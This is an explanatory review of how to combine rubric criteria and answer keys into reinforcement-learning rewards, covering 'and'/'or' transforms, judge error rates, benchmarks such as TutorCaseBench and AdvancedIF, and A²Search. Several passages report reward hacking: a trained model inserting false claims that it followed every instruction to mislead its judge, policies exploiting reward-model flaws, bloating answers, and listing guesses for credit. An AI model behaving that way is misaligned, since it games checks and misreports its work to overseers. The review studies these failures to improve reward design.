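Here p is the judge's original score, q_parent is the parent criterion's adjusted score, and λ is the share of the score that remains if the parent fails. For a criterion that applies only when its parent holds, λ is 0. Suppose the judge gives a haiku 0.9 for "breaks the limerick rhyme scheme" but only 0.1 for "contains a limerick". The adjusted score is 0.09, so the haiku loses a tenth of what it would lose under a plain weighted sum.

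Lv and colleagues compared this with a plain weighted sum, which ignores the dependencies, and with hard gating, in which a failed parent cancels everything that depends on it. Across three benchmarks, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 66.4 with the plain sum, 64.0 with hard gating and 72.6 with the softer adjustment. Lv and colleagues describe hard gating as brittle when judges are noisy, since one wrong mark on a parent can remove credit that the response deserved.

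### Adding rewards so that they mean "and" or "or"

The same problem arises when developers train several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and add their scores, because a very high score on one can cancel out a poor score on the other. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) transform the scores so that adding them works like a logical "and".

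They call a response good on some property if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the response's score, r_ref is the reference's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The transformed reward is the logarithm of that probability:

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. So if the judgements on the different properties are independent for a given prompt and response, the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every property.

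The logarithm also fits the standard training objective. With the KL penalty, the ideal trained policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(u/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. When β is 1, the multiplier is the probability that the response is good.

Wang and colleagues compare a response that has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties with one that has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. For each response, the raw scores, measured from the references, add up to about 4.39, so training on their sum wouldn't favour either. After the transformation, the multipliers are 0.81 and 0.446, which favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

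Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. They counted a response as a success only if a separate reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores. Some of this gain came from discouraging the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model, since the transformation gives little extra reward to responses that are already good. But the transformed sum also did better when the policy had moved only a little from its starting point, where such exploitation was rare. Wang and colleagues attribute that part of the gain mainly to the "and" effect.

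A counterpart for "or" follows from the same assumptions. This derivation is an extension of Wang and colleagues' result and not one of their tested methods:

1. The probability that a response is not good on option i is 1 − σ(rᵢ − rᵢ_ref), which equals σ(rᵢ_ref − rᵢ).
2. If the judgements are independent, the probability that it is good on none of the options is the product of these terms. Call this product F.
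3. The probability that it is good on at least one option is 1 − F, so the reward is u_or = log(1 − F).

1 − F is 0.99 for the balanced response above and 0.9945 for the lopsided one. The lopsided response now scores slightly higher, as it should if either property is enough.

The derivatives show the same incentives as before. A small increase in rᵢ raises the "and" reward at a rate of 1 − pᵢ and the "or" reward at a rate of pᵢ × F/(1 − F), where pᵢ = σ(rᵢ − rᵢ_ref). If pᵢ is 0.8 for a haiku and 0.5 for a limerick, the "and" rates are 0.2 for the haiku and 0.5 for the limerick, while the "or" rates are about 0.09 and 0.06.

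The choice of references matters a lot for the "or" reward. If the reference limerick is terrible, almost any limerick beats it and earns nearly full reward, however good the reference haiku is. A policy could then learn to write bad limericks because they're the easiest way to earn reward.

### Goals joined by "or" in reinforcement learning

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) defines similar combinations for agents that move around simulated worlds. The reward for "or" is the maximum of two tasks' rewards, and the reward for "and" is the minimum. The reward for "not" is the sum of the highest and lowest possible rewards, minus the task's own reward. In a simple video game, an agent learned two tasks, collecting blue objects and collecting squares. Without further training, it could then collect anything blue or square, only blue squares,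 or objects with exactly one of the two features.

Earlier researchers had approximated "and" by averaging the rewards for each task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks, going to the left of a map and going to the bottom. The average gives some reward for ending up at the top left, which satisfies only the first task. An equal-weight rubric has the same problem when it gives half marks for meeting half of a joint request.

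Combining the rewards is not enough to produce the right behaviour without new training. An agent normally learns the value of heading for its nearest goal, so it may not have learned the value of a more distant goal that two tasks share. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore had their agent learn a separate value for reaching each goal. Their proofs assume that actions have predictable results and that tasks differ only in their final rewards. The full algebra also requires those rewards to take only two values, such as pass and fail.

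Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, simplify this by treating each task as a set of goals. "Or" is then the union of two sets, and "and" is their intersection. Sets of acceptable responses work the same way. The set for "a haiku or a limerick" contains every response acceptable for either request alone.

The method can break down when actions have uncertain results. An agent that might slip may do better to head for an area with several acceptable goals, even if another goal is closer. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that, in the worst case, every possible set of goals needs a different best action. With 16 goals, that is 65,535 sets. The results of actions are certain when a language model writes a single response, because each word it generates is added to the text, but not in a conversation, where the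 user's replies are uncertain.

Combining behaviours instead of goals can also go wrong. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, imagine a rat that has learned two routes to a large cheese, one by way of a small blue cheese and the other by way of a small pink one. Averaging the routes could send the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones.

A goal can also be defined with an "or". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a composite goal as a list of alternatives, each with one or more steps, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. In the paper's example, a robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. Suppose the repair would work 70% of the time and the robot would find an engineer 90% of the time. If the robot has time for only one, it should look for the engineer,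 and its success rate is 90%. The formula for independent options gives 97%, but that applies only if the robot can try both. The paper's proof uses such choices between incompatible alternatives. A competent agent's choice shows which alternative is more likely to work, and enough of these choices show how the agent's environment behaves.

### How judging errors add up

All these formulas need a judge to decide whether a response meets each criterion, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of criteria. Suppose there are five criteria, and the judge is wrong about each one 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the judge gets all five right with probability 0.95⁵, or 77.4%. There is therefore a 22.6% chance that the any-of rule gives full reward to a response that meets none of the criteria, and the same chance that the all-of rule gives no reward to a response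 that meets all five.

False passes do less damage under the all-of rule. A response that misses one of the five criteria passes at most 5% of the time, and one that misses all five almost never passes.

Real judges can make one kind of error much more often than the other. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. It passed 10.4% of the items that were missing but failed only 0.1% of those that were present. In one case, it gave credit for the expansion valve to an answer about how a refrigerator works that never mentioned one. If errors at these rates were independent, a response that met none of five criteria would pass an any-of rule 42% of the time, while one that met all five would fail an all-of rule only 0.5% of the time.

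But the errors in Zhu's experiment weren't independent. Three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors. Clustering lowers the any-of false-pass rate, since several false passes on the same response do no more harm than one. If the errors always occurred together, that rate would be 10.4% instead of 42%, but some prompts would then be unusually easy to exploit.

Stronger judges also make mistakes. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 criteria that people had marked as met or unmet. Each judge's score was the average of its accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. The best score was 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on records of coding work. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be too lenient. The arithmetic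 above suggests using a strict judge for an any-of reward and a more lenient one for a long all-of checklist. But a judge's strictness can vary with the task, and GPT-5.4 was more lenient on the research reports.

Taking a majority vote among judges can reduce false passes. If three judges each wrongly pass 5% of unmet criteria and their errors are independent, the majority wrongly passes 0.7%. The any-of false-pass rate for five criteria then falls from 22.6% to 3.6%. Peng and colleagues found that repeated votes by a single judge improved accuracy, but most of the benefit came within three to five votes, because voting can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

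Using different judges may not fix this either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases that one judging model had confidently got wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their errors had been independent. Peng and colleagues compared all the errors of three leading judges and found less overlap: 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. Extra judges are therefore likely to catch some mistakes, but fewer of those a judge makes confidently.

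## Checklists whose criteria are alternatives rather than joint requirements

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can produce the wrong reward if the rubric adds up the wrong things. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the standard weighted sum, in which a criterion for something the response should avoid can have a negative weight. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the judge marks as met, divided by the total of the positive weights and clipped to the range 0 to 1.

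Suppose the rubric for the rain prompt has three criteria of equal weight: "is about rain", "contains a good haiku" and "contains a good limerick". A good haiku or a good limerick about rain meets two of the three and scores 0.67. A response with both scores 1.

Changing the weights doesn't help. The haiku and the limerick each lose the share of the reward assigned to the other form, so both can score 1 only if both shares are zero. In that case, a paragraph of prose about rain would also score 1.

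Losing a third of the score does no harm by itself, because GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt. If all 16 responses each contain one good poem, they all score 0.67, and training doesn't push the policy towards or away from any of them. But if one response contains both poems, it scores 1 and the average rises to 0.69, so training pushes the policy towards that response and away from the other 15.

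### Teaching strategies as alternatives

*TutorCaseBench*, the test of AI tutors from October 2026, uses an any-of rule instead of a weighted sum. Its developers used Google's Gemini models to turn 300 published case studies of students into 923 short dialogues. Each dialogue has six turns and ends with the student doing something hard for a tutor to handle, such as refusing to work, getting upset or no longer paying attention. The tested model receives the dialogue and one sentence of context, then writes either the tutor's next response or a plan for the following weeks. There are 1,560 of these open-ended items, 824 for immediate responses and 736 for long-term plans.

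The rubrics come from strategies that worked for the student in the case study. They contain 2.9 criteria on average for immediate responses and 2.45 for plans. One student, for example, had trouble with language and read "5 times more" as an instruction to add. The case study's solution was to use simpler words, such as "double" or "triple". The tested models corrected the answer, explained multiplication or asked the student why he had added, and all failed the item.

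*TutorCaseBench* requires a response to meet only one criterion because a tutor doesn't need to combine several approaches in one reply. Requiring several could favour broad, abstract responses over those that clearly apply a single approach.

Even with this lenient rule, the best model succeeded only 55.8% of the time. An appendix gives the average share of criteria each model met, which is what an equal-weight sum would measure.

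| Model | Met at least one criterion (%) | Average share of criteria met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.7 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.2 | 26.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.0 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2 | 22.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 44.3 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 41.7 | 19.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 40.3 | 18.6 |
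| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.7 | 13.9 |

The two measures rank the models in the same order, except that GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemma 4 31B swap places. Those two models are within 0.3 points of each other on both measures.

The any-of formula for independent options helps explain this. In its immediate responses, Claude Opus 4.7 met 35.8% of the criteria. With 2.9 criteria per rubric, the formula predicts it would meet at least one about 72% of the time, and it did so 67.0% of the time. For long-term plans, the formula predicts 44%, and the result was 43.3%. So for these models, the average share of criteria met nearly determines the success rate.

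The two measures may still not work equally well as rewards. A policy trained on the average share could keep increasing its reward by adding a second and third strategy to every reply, but it would gain much less by doing so under the any-of rule. The benchmark's concern about broad, abstract replies is reasonable, but its results don't test it because they only compare finished models.

The any-of rule also makes each criterion more important, because meeting one is enough to pass. The prompt that generates the rubrics calls for what "this student uniquely requires" and describes the criteria as a checklist, without stating that meeting one is enough. It also allows criteria that require something to be absent from the response. A criterion such as "does not correct the student immediately" would make sense in a joint checklist, but under an any-of rule a poor reply could pass just by not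 correcting the student.

But a good reply can fail because its strategy isn't in the case study. People who checked a sample of the rubrics against the case studies fully approved of 69.3% and partly approved of the rest, often because a criterion was too specific. The 55.8% therefore measures how often the best model found a documented strategy, and the model may have given acceptable replies more often than that.

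The choice of judge seems to matter less. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 re-marked the responses to a sample of the items. Chance-corrected agreement between pairs of judges was 0.76 to 0.77 on single criteria and 0.75 to 0.76 on whether a response succeeded. The any-of rule hardly magnified the judges' disagreements here.

### Criteria that have to hold together

In medicine, many criteria are joint requirements, and adding up their scores can do a lot of harm. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer medical questions with a weighted-sum reward. It then measured coverage, the score on detailed criteria of the kind used in training, and appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria never used in training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

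Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. One criterion was that the reply should not bury the referral in text.

The paper's alternative, ProRubric, combines all-of groups with a weighted sum, as described earlier. Its two to five groups follow the stages of a task. In a medical consultation, the stages are ruling out dangerous conditions, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response does something like delay urgent care.

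The researchers also trained a version with the original criteria grouped but not reworded, to separate the effect of grouping from that of rewriting. The table's figures are averages over three training runs, except those for the untrained model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 27.1 | 30.4 |
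| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping alone recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness. The full method recovered another 1.9, but results varied by about 3 points between runs, so that difference could be noise. Rewriting mattered more in science, where ProRubric recovered 7.5 points and no method that kept the criteria separate or left their wording unchanged recovered more than 3.2.

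In a test on the untrained model's answers, adding the name of a relevant item without any analysis raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. The same edit lowered the reward by 0.3 under word-for-word grouping.

These results are strong evidence against rewarding each criterion separately, but weaker evidence for giving each group all-or-nothing credit. Partial credit for each group worked about as well, and so did a judge that read the original checklist and gave one overall score. The paper doesn't claim that all-or-nothing credit is better. All the grouped and overall-score versions also left appropriateness well below the untrained model's 54.1.

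On a smaller set of prompts, weighted-sum training lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Writing prompts often have many acceptable responses, so this gain makes it harder to attribute all the damage to the weighted sum. The paper does not establish why writing differed.

ProRubric's grouping could handle alternatives worse than a weighted sum does. "Contains a good haiku" and "contains a good limerick" are both about the form of the poem, so a model sorting the criteria might put them in the same group. A good haiku would then earn nothing for the group, whereas a weighted sum would give it half.

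He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, compared rewards on a clearer case of joint requirements. Their benchmark has 1,645 prompts with many instructions each, covering tone, format, length, things to avoid and so on. The rubrics contain between six and ten criteria on average, depending on the type of prompt, and a response counts only if it meets all of them. They trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with three rewards:

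- all-or-nothing, which pays 1 if the response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise
- fractional, which pays the share of criteria met
- hybrid, which is the average of the other two

Each score below is the percentage of responses that met every criterion. System-prompt instructions are those a developer gives the model before the conversation starts.

| Reward | Complex single request | Instructions from earlier turns | System-prompt instructions | Reported average |
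|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward had the best average. The hybrid reward's reported average is 55.7, but its three scores average 52.8. The reported figure is the same as its score for complex single requests, so it may be a copying error. If the three scores are right, the hybrid did slightly worse on average than the fractional reward, and the averages no longer follow the order from strict to lenient. The fractional reward scored 8 points higher than all-or-nothing on instructions from earlier turns.

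The all-or-nothing reward has an advantage on the benchmark because the benchmark scores responses in the same way. This scoring is fair here, since a user who gives seven instructions wants the model to follow all seven. He et al. also suggest that the fractional reward may be noisier, because the judge can be wrong about individual criteria.

The risk that every response scores 0 was probably small for Llama 4 Maverick, which already met every criterion on about half of the benchmark's prompts. The risk could be larger with a weaker model or a longer checklist.

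The strict reward also makes it easy to add a veto. Early in their experiments, He and colleagues found the model inserting claims that it had followed all the instructions, which misled the judge. They added one criterion against such text and another against responses that stop mid-sentence. If the rubric had seven other criteria, failing either addition would lower a fractional reward by a ninth of its maximum but reduce an all-or-nothing reward to zero.

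### Putting the "or" inside a criterion

The simplest way to handle alternatives is to combine them in one criterion, such as "contains a good haiku or a good limerick". The judge decides whether the response meets it, and the weighted sum counts only one item. A penalty can also work. For example, "is about rain" could have a weight of 1 and "contains neither a good haiku nor a good limerick" a weight of −1. A response about rain then scores 1 if it contains either poem or both, and 0 if it contains neither.

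The "or" has to join whole options, though. Suppose a rubric writer splits the forms into three criteria:

- has three lines or five lines
- has a haiku's syllable pattern or a limerick's rhyme scheme
- has an image of rain or a joke about rain

A three-line joke with the wrong number of syllables and no rhymes would meet two of the three criteria, although it is neither a haiku nor a limerick.

A criterion can also cover alternatives by describing what they have in common instead of listing them. In law exams, for example, two students can reach opposite conclusions and both deserve high marks. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and language models grade written legal answers, explains that German examiners must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, though they can give fewer points for a weak argument. Nagl therefore recommends criteria that credit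 the argument whatever its result. A criterion such as "weighs the arguments for and against validity" lets a student earn credit for either conclusion, whereas "concludes that the contract is valid" would penalise a student who argued well for the opposite view.

The drawback of a broad criterion is that it leaves more to the judge. Nagl reports that graders agree more on yes-or-no criteria than on finer scales, partly because yes-or-no criteria discard information. "Contains a good haiku or a good limerick" is a yes-or-no criterion, but the judge still has to decide what "good" means for both forms.

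### Separate paths and the higher of two scores

When the options differ a lot, each can have its own set of criteria, and the grader chooses the set that fits the response.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *REFGRADER*, built a system that does this for proofs of mathematical olympiad problems. It works in five steps:

1. Sort the known solutions to a problem into groups that use similar approaches.
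2. Find the group closest to the proof being graded.
3. Break the solution from that group into its main ideas.
4. Divide seven points among them to make a rubric.
5. Grade the proof against the rubric.

They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader on two sets of proofs written by language models. The table shows the average distance from human grades on a seven-point scale.

| Grading method | MathArena proofs | International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist |
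|---|---|---|
| Grade directly | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Use a matching solution, but no rubric | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Make a rubric from the matching solution | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Best variant of the rubric | 1.26 | 1.19 |

Most of the improvement came from the rubric rather than the matching solution alone. Mahdavi and colleagues didn't compare these results with rubrics made from a solution that took a different approach, so it is unclear how much matching the approach contributed.

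The paths also need comparable scores. Nagl gives an example in which question A is worth four points and question B six, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A student who defends "no" well never reaches B. Marking this student out of ten penalises a legitimate solution by capping the score at four, while marking out of four allows full marks for much less work. Nagl leaves it to the examiner to set a fair total.

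Scoring each path out of its own total is right for the rain prompt, because the user wants one poem and doesn't care which path takes more skill. A helpfulness reward only has to measure whether the user got what they asked for, unlike an exam, which has to measure what the student can do.

A grader can score the response against every rubric and keep the highest score, without choosing the path in advance. This applies the maximum rule to whole rubrics. With one rubric for haikus and one for limericks, the three-line joke can no longer combine credit from both. It scores 0.33 because it meets one of three criteria on each rubric.

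Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, used alternative rubrics to grade calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. Most problems had a fixed rubric, which gave points for particular steps, and a flexible rubric, which could credit unusual but valid methods. A language model graded the work separately with each rubric and kept the higher score. On the harder quizzes in two courses, this method matched the teaching assistants' scores more closely than either rubric alone.

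Part of the gain may have come simply from raising the scores. Across the wider set of quizzes, the system's scores were still 0.40 points below the assistants' on average, so any rule that raised them could have narrowed the gap. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully compare the rule with others, such as averaging.

Reviewers checked 3,851 of the system's grades and comments and found 10.7% of the evaluations incorrect. Apart from misreading handwriting, the system's common mistakes were taking marks off valid methods that weren't in the rubric and being too lenient with explanations that followed familiar steps but were badly reasoned. Keeping the higher score helps with the first mistake but can aggravate the second, because a bad explanation needs to get an undeserved high score on only one of the two rubrics. Training would then reward a policy for exploiting whichever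 rubric is easier to exploit.

Nagl warns that if an answer contradicts itself, the judge shouldn't pick whichever path would score best. For the rain prompt, a good haiku followed by a bad limerick probably still serves the user. But a legal opinion that argues for both conclusions without choosing one fails on either path.

### What dependency graphs can and can't express

Lv and colleagues take another approach, keeping one checklist and adjusting its scores for dependencies between criteria. Before training, their method, GEAR, builds a graph of these dependencies for each prompt, using three kinds of link. If a response completely fails the earlier criterion, the later one keeps 60% of its score when the link is a weak prerequisite, 20% when it is a strong prerequisite, and none when it is an activation link, which is used for criteria that apply only in certain cases.

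GEAR also improved the results of existing training methods. With a 7-billion-parameter model, adding it to a version of Gunjal and colleagues' weighted-sum method raised the average score on three benchmarks from 59.6 to 65.1.

But the graph doesn't turn a weighted sum into an any-of rule. A link can only lower a criterion's score, and the reward formula still divides by all the positive weights. Take four criteria of equal weight:

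- contains a haiku
- the haiku has the right syllables
- contains a limerick
- the limerick rhymes

A good haiku meets the first two criteria and scores 0.5. The graph correctly treats the limerick's rhymes as irrelevant to a haiku, but the haiku still loses the points for them.

The graph is more useful for penalties. For example, a rubric could give "contains a haiku or a limerick" a weight of 1, with a penalty of 0.5 for bad syllables that applies only if there is a haiku and a penalty of 0.5 for bad rhymes that applies only if there is a limerick. The good haiku, the good limerick and the good pair each score 1. The bad pair scores 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the prose also scores 0. This works because the only criterion that earns points accepts either form, and the graph applies each penalty only to the relevant kind of poem. The rubric is an illustration that Lv and colleagues did not test.

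### When there are too many good responses to list

Some researchers doubt that checklists can work at all when valid responses differ greatly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes several reasons for concern.

A mathematical result shows that for any fixed, finite checklist, there is some possible measure of quality that the checklist doesn't predict at all. This is a real problem for a single checklist that has to cover every task, but much less of one for a rubric written for one prompt, because the measure it fails to predict may not be what this user wants. Chen and colleagues themselves take the result as a reason to vary the criteria with the task.

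Checklists are also worse at distinguishing good responses from excellent ones than bad responses from acceptable ones. In JudgmentBench, a study that both Chen and colleagues and Nagl discuss, practising attorneys assessed legal answers written at three levels of quality. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they scored the answers with rubrics.

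Nagl replies that this test suited comparisons unusually well. The researchers had created the quality levels by prompting a model, so the better answers were better in every way. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are meant to detect those differences. And on exams from US law schools, comparing answers in pairs with the professor's rubric did no better than scoring them against it directly.

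When a prompt has several acceptable responses, a checklist's inability to rank good responses can be an advantage. If a user would be happy with either a haiku or a limerick, a rubric that gives both full marks is correct, while a judge who has to pick a winner adds a preference between forms that the user never expressed. The limitation matters when responses differ in quality. A checklist may give a competent haiku and an excellent one the same score, in which case training does not favor the excellent one.

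A bad rubric can also be worse than no rubric. Chen and colleagues report that rubrics generated without special care lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of judging models, from 55.6% to 42.9%. They also note that model-written rubrics tend to focus on surface features such as format and length. This focus makes a rubric more likely to list each option separately.

Still, the proof-grading results suggest that a structured rubric helps when solutions vary, provided it suits the response's approach. A checklist could also filter out unacceptable responses, and comparisons could then rank those within the same option, such as two haiku. Nagl points to a similar combination, in which a judge compares an answer with fixed examples and gives a reason for each criterion, but says nobody has tested it on legal answers.

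## Answer keys that list one right answer when there are several

A question with a short factual answer usually doesn't need a rubric, because a program or judge can check each response against an answer key. But if several answers are correct and the key lists only one, the checker marks the others wrong.

Suppose the key for "Name a colour of the rainbow" contains only "red". The policy gives 16 responses, of which four are "red", ten are other rainbow colours and two are "brown". The average reward is 0.25, so GRPO makes "red" more likely and everything else less likely. Training discourages "blue" as strongly as "brown". If the key contained all seven colours, the average would be 0.875, and training would discourage only "brown".

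### Other wordings and other answers

Sometimes a correct response fails because it writes the stored answer in a different form. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which a program that compares text may treat as different. A better test of equivalence fixes this.

Testing whether a response is equivalent to the stored answer doesn't help when the response gives a different answer that is also correct. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) discusses a question that asks which company owns the label of the singer who recorded "What Kind of Love". The singer, Rodney Crowell, has released music on several labels. The stored answer is Warner Music Group, which owns one of them, but Sony Music Entertainment owns another. Even a perfect equivalence test would reject "Sony" because Sony and Warner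 are different companies, so someone has to add Sony to the key.

Sometimes the answer in the key and an alternative are both true but not equivalent. For a question about where Hayranidil Kadın's husband died, the key lists Constantinople, and the alternative is Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople. A judge could reasonably accept or reject the more specific answer.

When acceptable answers differ only in wording, a policy can learn the wording that the checker accepts, often with little harm to the user, although Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected English. If the answers differ in substance, the policy has to abandon a valid answer, and the question doesn't show which one the key's author chose.

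### How A²Search finds the missing answers

A²Search finds alternative answers automatically and then trains a model on them. Zhang, Niu and colleagues started with 49,938 questions from three datasets, each with one reference answer. They added alternatives in four steps:

1. **Sampling.** Five models that could search Wikipedia answered every question 16 times each, making about 3.99 million attempts.
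2. **Filtering.** The researchers removed answers that meant the same as the stored one, along with exact duplicates. If a model never found the stored answer in its 16 attempts, they assumed it couldn't solve the question and discarded all its answers to it. This left 208,829 attempts.
3. **Verification.** Four other language models judged whether the search results in each attempt supported its answer. The researchers kept an answer if at least three of the four found it fully supported, which left 19,529 attempts.
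4. **Grouping.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet merged answers with the same meaning, such as "five" and "5", so that each counted once.

The process found alternative answers for 19.0% of the questions. The share was 27.6% in MuSiQue, 19.3% in Natural Questions and 7.2% in 2Wiki. MuSiQue's questions chain several facts together, so a different choice at one step can change the final answer.

The voting threshold strongly affected how often human checkers agreed with the answers. In a sample of 100 answers, they agreed with 64% when one supporting vote was enough, 96% when three were required, and 99% when four were required. However, requiring the fourth vote would have eliminated about half the remaining attempts. The checkers were two of the paper's co-authors.

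The 19.0% is probably too low in one respect. A model that answers "Sony" all 16 times looks incapable under the filtering rule, so the researchers would discard a valid alternative because the model gave it consistently. But some accepted alternatives look doubtful. One of the paper's examples asks who described the most influential Islamic philosopher as one of the greatest thinkers. The stored answer is George Sarton, who used nearly those words about Avicenna. The alternative is Oliver Leaman, who called Mulla Sadra arguably the most important philosopher in the Muslim world in the last four hundred years. That is similar praise, but it doesn't quite answer the question.

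### A reward for sets of answers

The A²Search policy can give several answers in one response. Its reward depends on F1, which balances precision and recall and simplifies to

F1 = 2 × matches / (answers given + answers stored)

The reward is 0 if the response has the wrong format, 0.1 if the format is right but no answer matches, and 1 − 0.4 × (1 − F1) if at least one answer matches. Two wordings of the same stored answer count as one match, so a policy can't gain by repeating itself.

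| Stored answers | Answers given | F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1 | 1 |
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi, Atlanta | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Tbilisi, Atlanta | Tbilisi | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Tbilisi, Atlanta | Tbilisi, Atlanta | 1 | 1 |
| Tbilisi, Atlanta | Tbilisi, Atlanta, Savannah | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Tbilisi, Atlanta | Savannah | 0 | 0.10 |

Saparina and Lapata used recall for ambiguous requests and precision for the rest, whereas F1 handles both with one formula. (Rewards that compare a whole group of responses, to keep a policy's answers varied, serve a different purpose.)

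F1 suits the Georgia question but not a question that asks for any one of several answers. If the key for "Name a colour of the rainbow" contains all seven colours, "red" scores only 0.25 and the full list scores 1, so training would push the policy to list all seven. Precision alone would work better. "Red" and "red and blue" would both score 1, and "red and brown" would score 0.5.

### What the comparison with single-answer training isolates

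For comparison, Zhang, Niu and colleagues trained a second model, SinSearch, on the same questions with only the original stored answers. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks of multi-step questions for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. SinSearch gives one answer per attempt, so the researchers also scored sets of three attempts.

| Model | F1, 3B | Recall, 3B | F1, 7B | Recall, 7B |
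|---|---|---|---|---|
| SinSearch, one attempt | 35.8 | 35.8 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| SinSearch, three attempts | 37.7 | 43.2 | 46.0 | 49.8 |
| A²Search, one attempt | 43.1 | 44.9 | 48.4 | 51.2 |

SinSearch and A²Search were trained on the same questions, but they differed in more than the answer key. SinSearch's instructions called for one answer, while A²Search's allowed up to three, and only A²Search could raise its reward by giving more than one. The comparison therefore shows that the changes together work better than single-answer training, but not how much of the gain comes from the alternative answers in the key.

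The three-attempt scores suggest that much of the gain in recall comes from giving more answers. With three attempts, SinSearch came within 2 points of A²Search's recall at both sizes, though its F1 was lower because more of its answers were wrong. To separate the causes, one experiment could let a policy give several answers but keep the single-answer keys. Another could train a policy to give one answer and count any of the stored alternatives as correct.

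Most of the benchmarks assume a single correct answer, which limits what their scores can show. A model that finds a valid alternative gets no credit for it and loses precision. AmbigQA provides more direct evidence because human annotators recorded alternative answers to its questions. On AmbigQA, A²Search scored 48.1 and SinSearch 44.6 with 7B models, and they scored 43.1 and 38.2 with 3B models.

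### Why an any-of checker invites a list of guesses

When a key lists several answers, a checker should accept a response that gives any one of them, but not every response that contains a match. Otherwise, a policy that can't determine the capital of Australia can answer "Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne" and get full reward, although the user still doesn't know which city is the capital.

F1 charges for the extra answers, but in A²Search the charge is small. Suppose the key has one answer, the policy's first guess is right with probability 0.6, and its second guess is right with probability q. A correct answer in a list of two earns 0.867. The expected rewards are:

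- one guess: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64
- two guesses: (0.6 + q) × 0.867 + (0.4 − q) × 0.1 = 0.56 + 0.767q

The second guess raises the expected reward if q is above about 10%. If the reward were F1 itself, with 0 for a miss, q would have to be above 30%.

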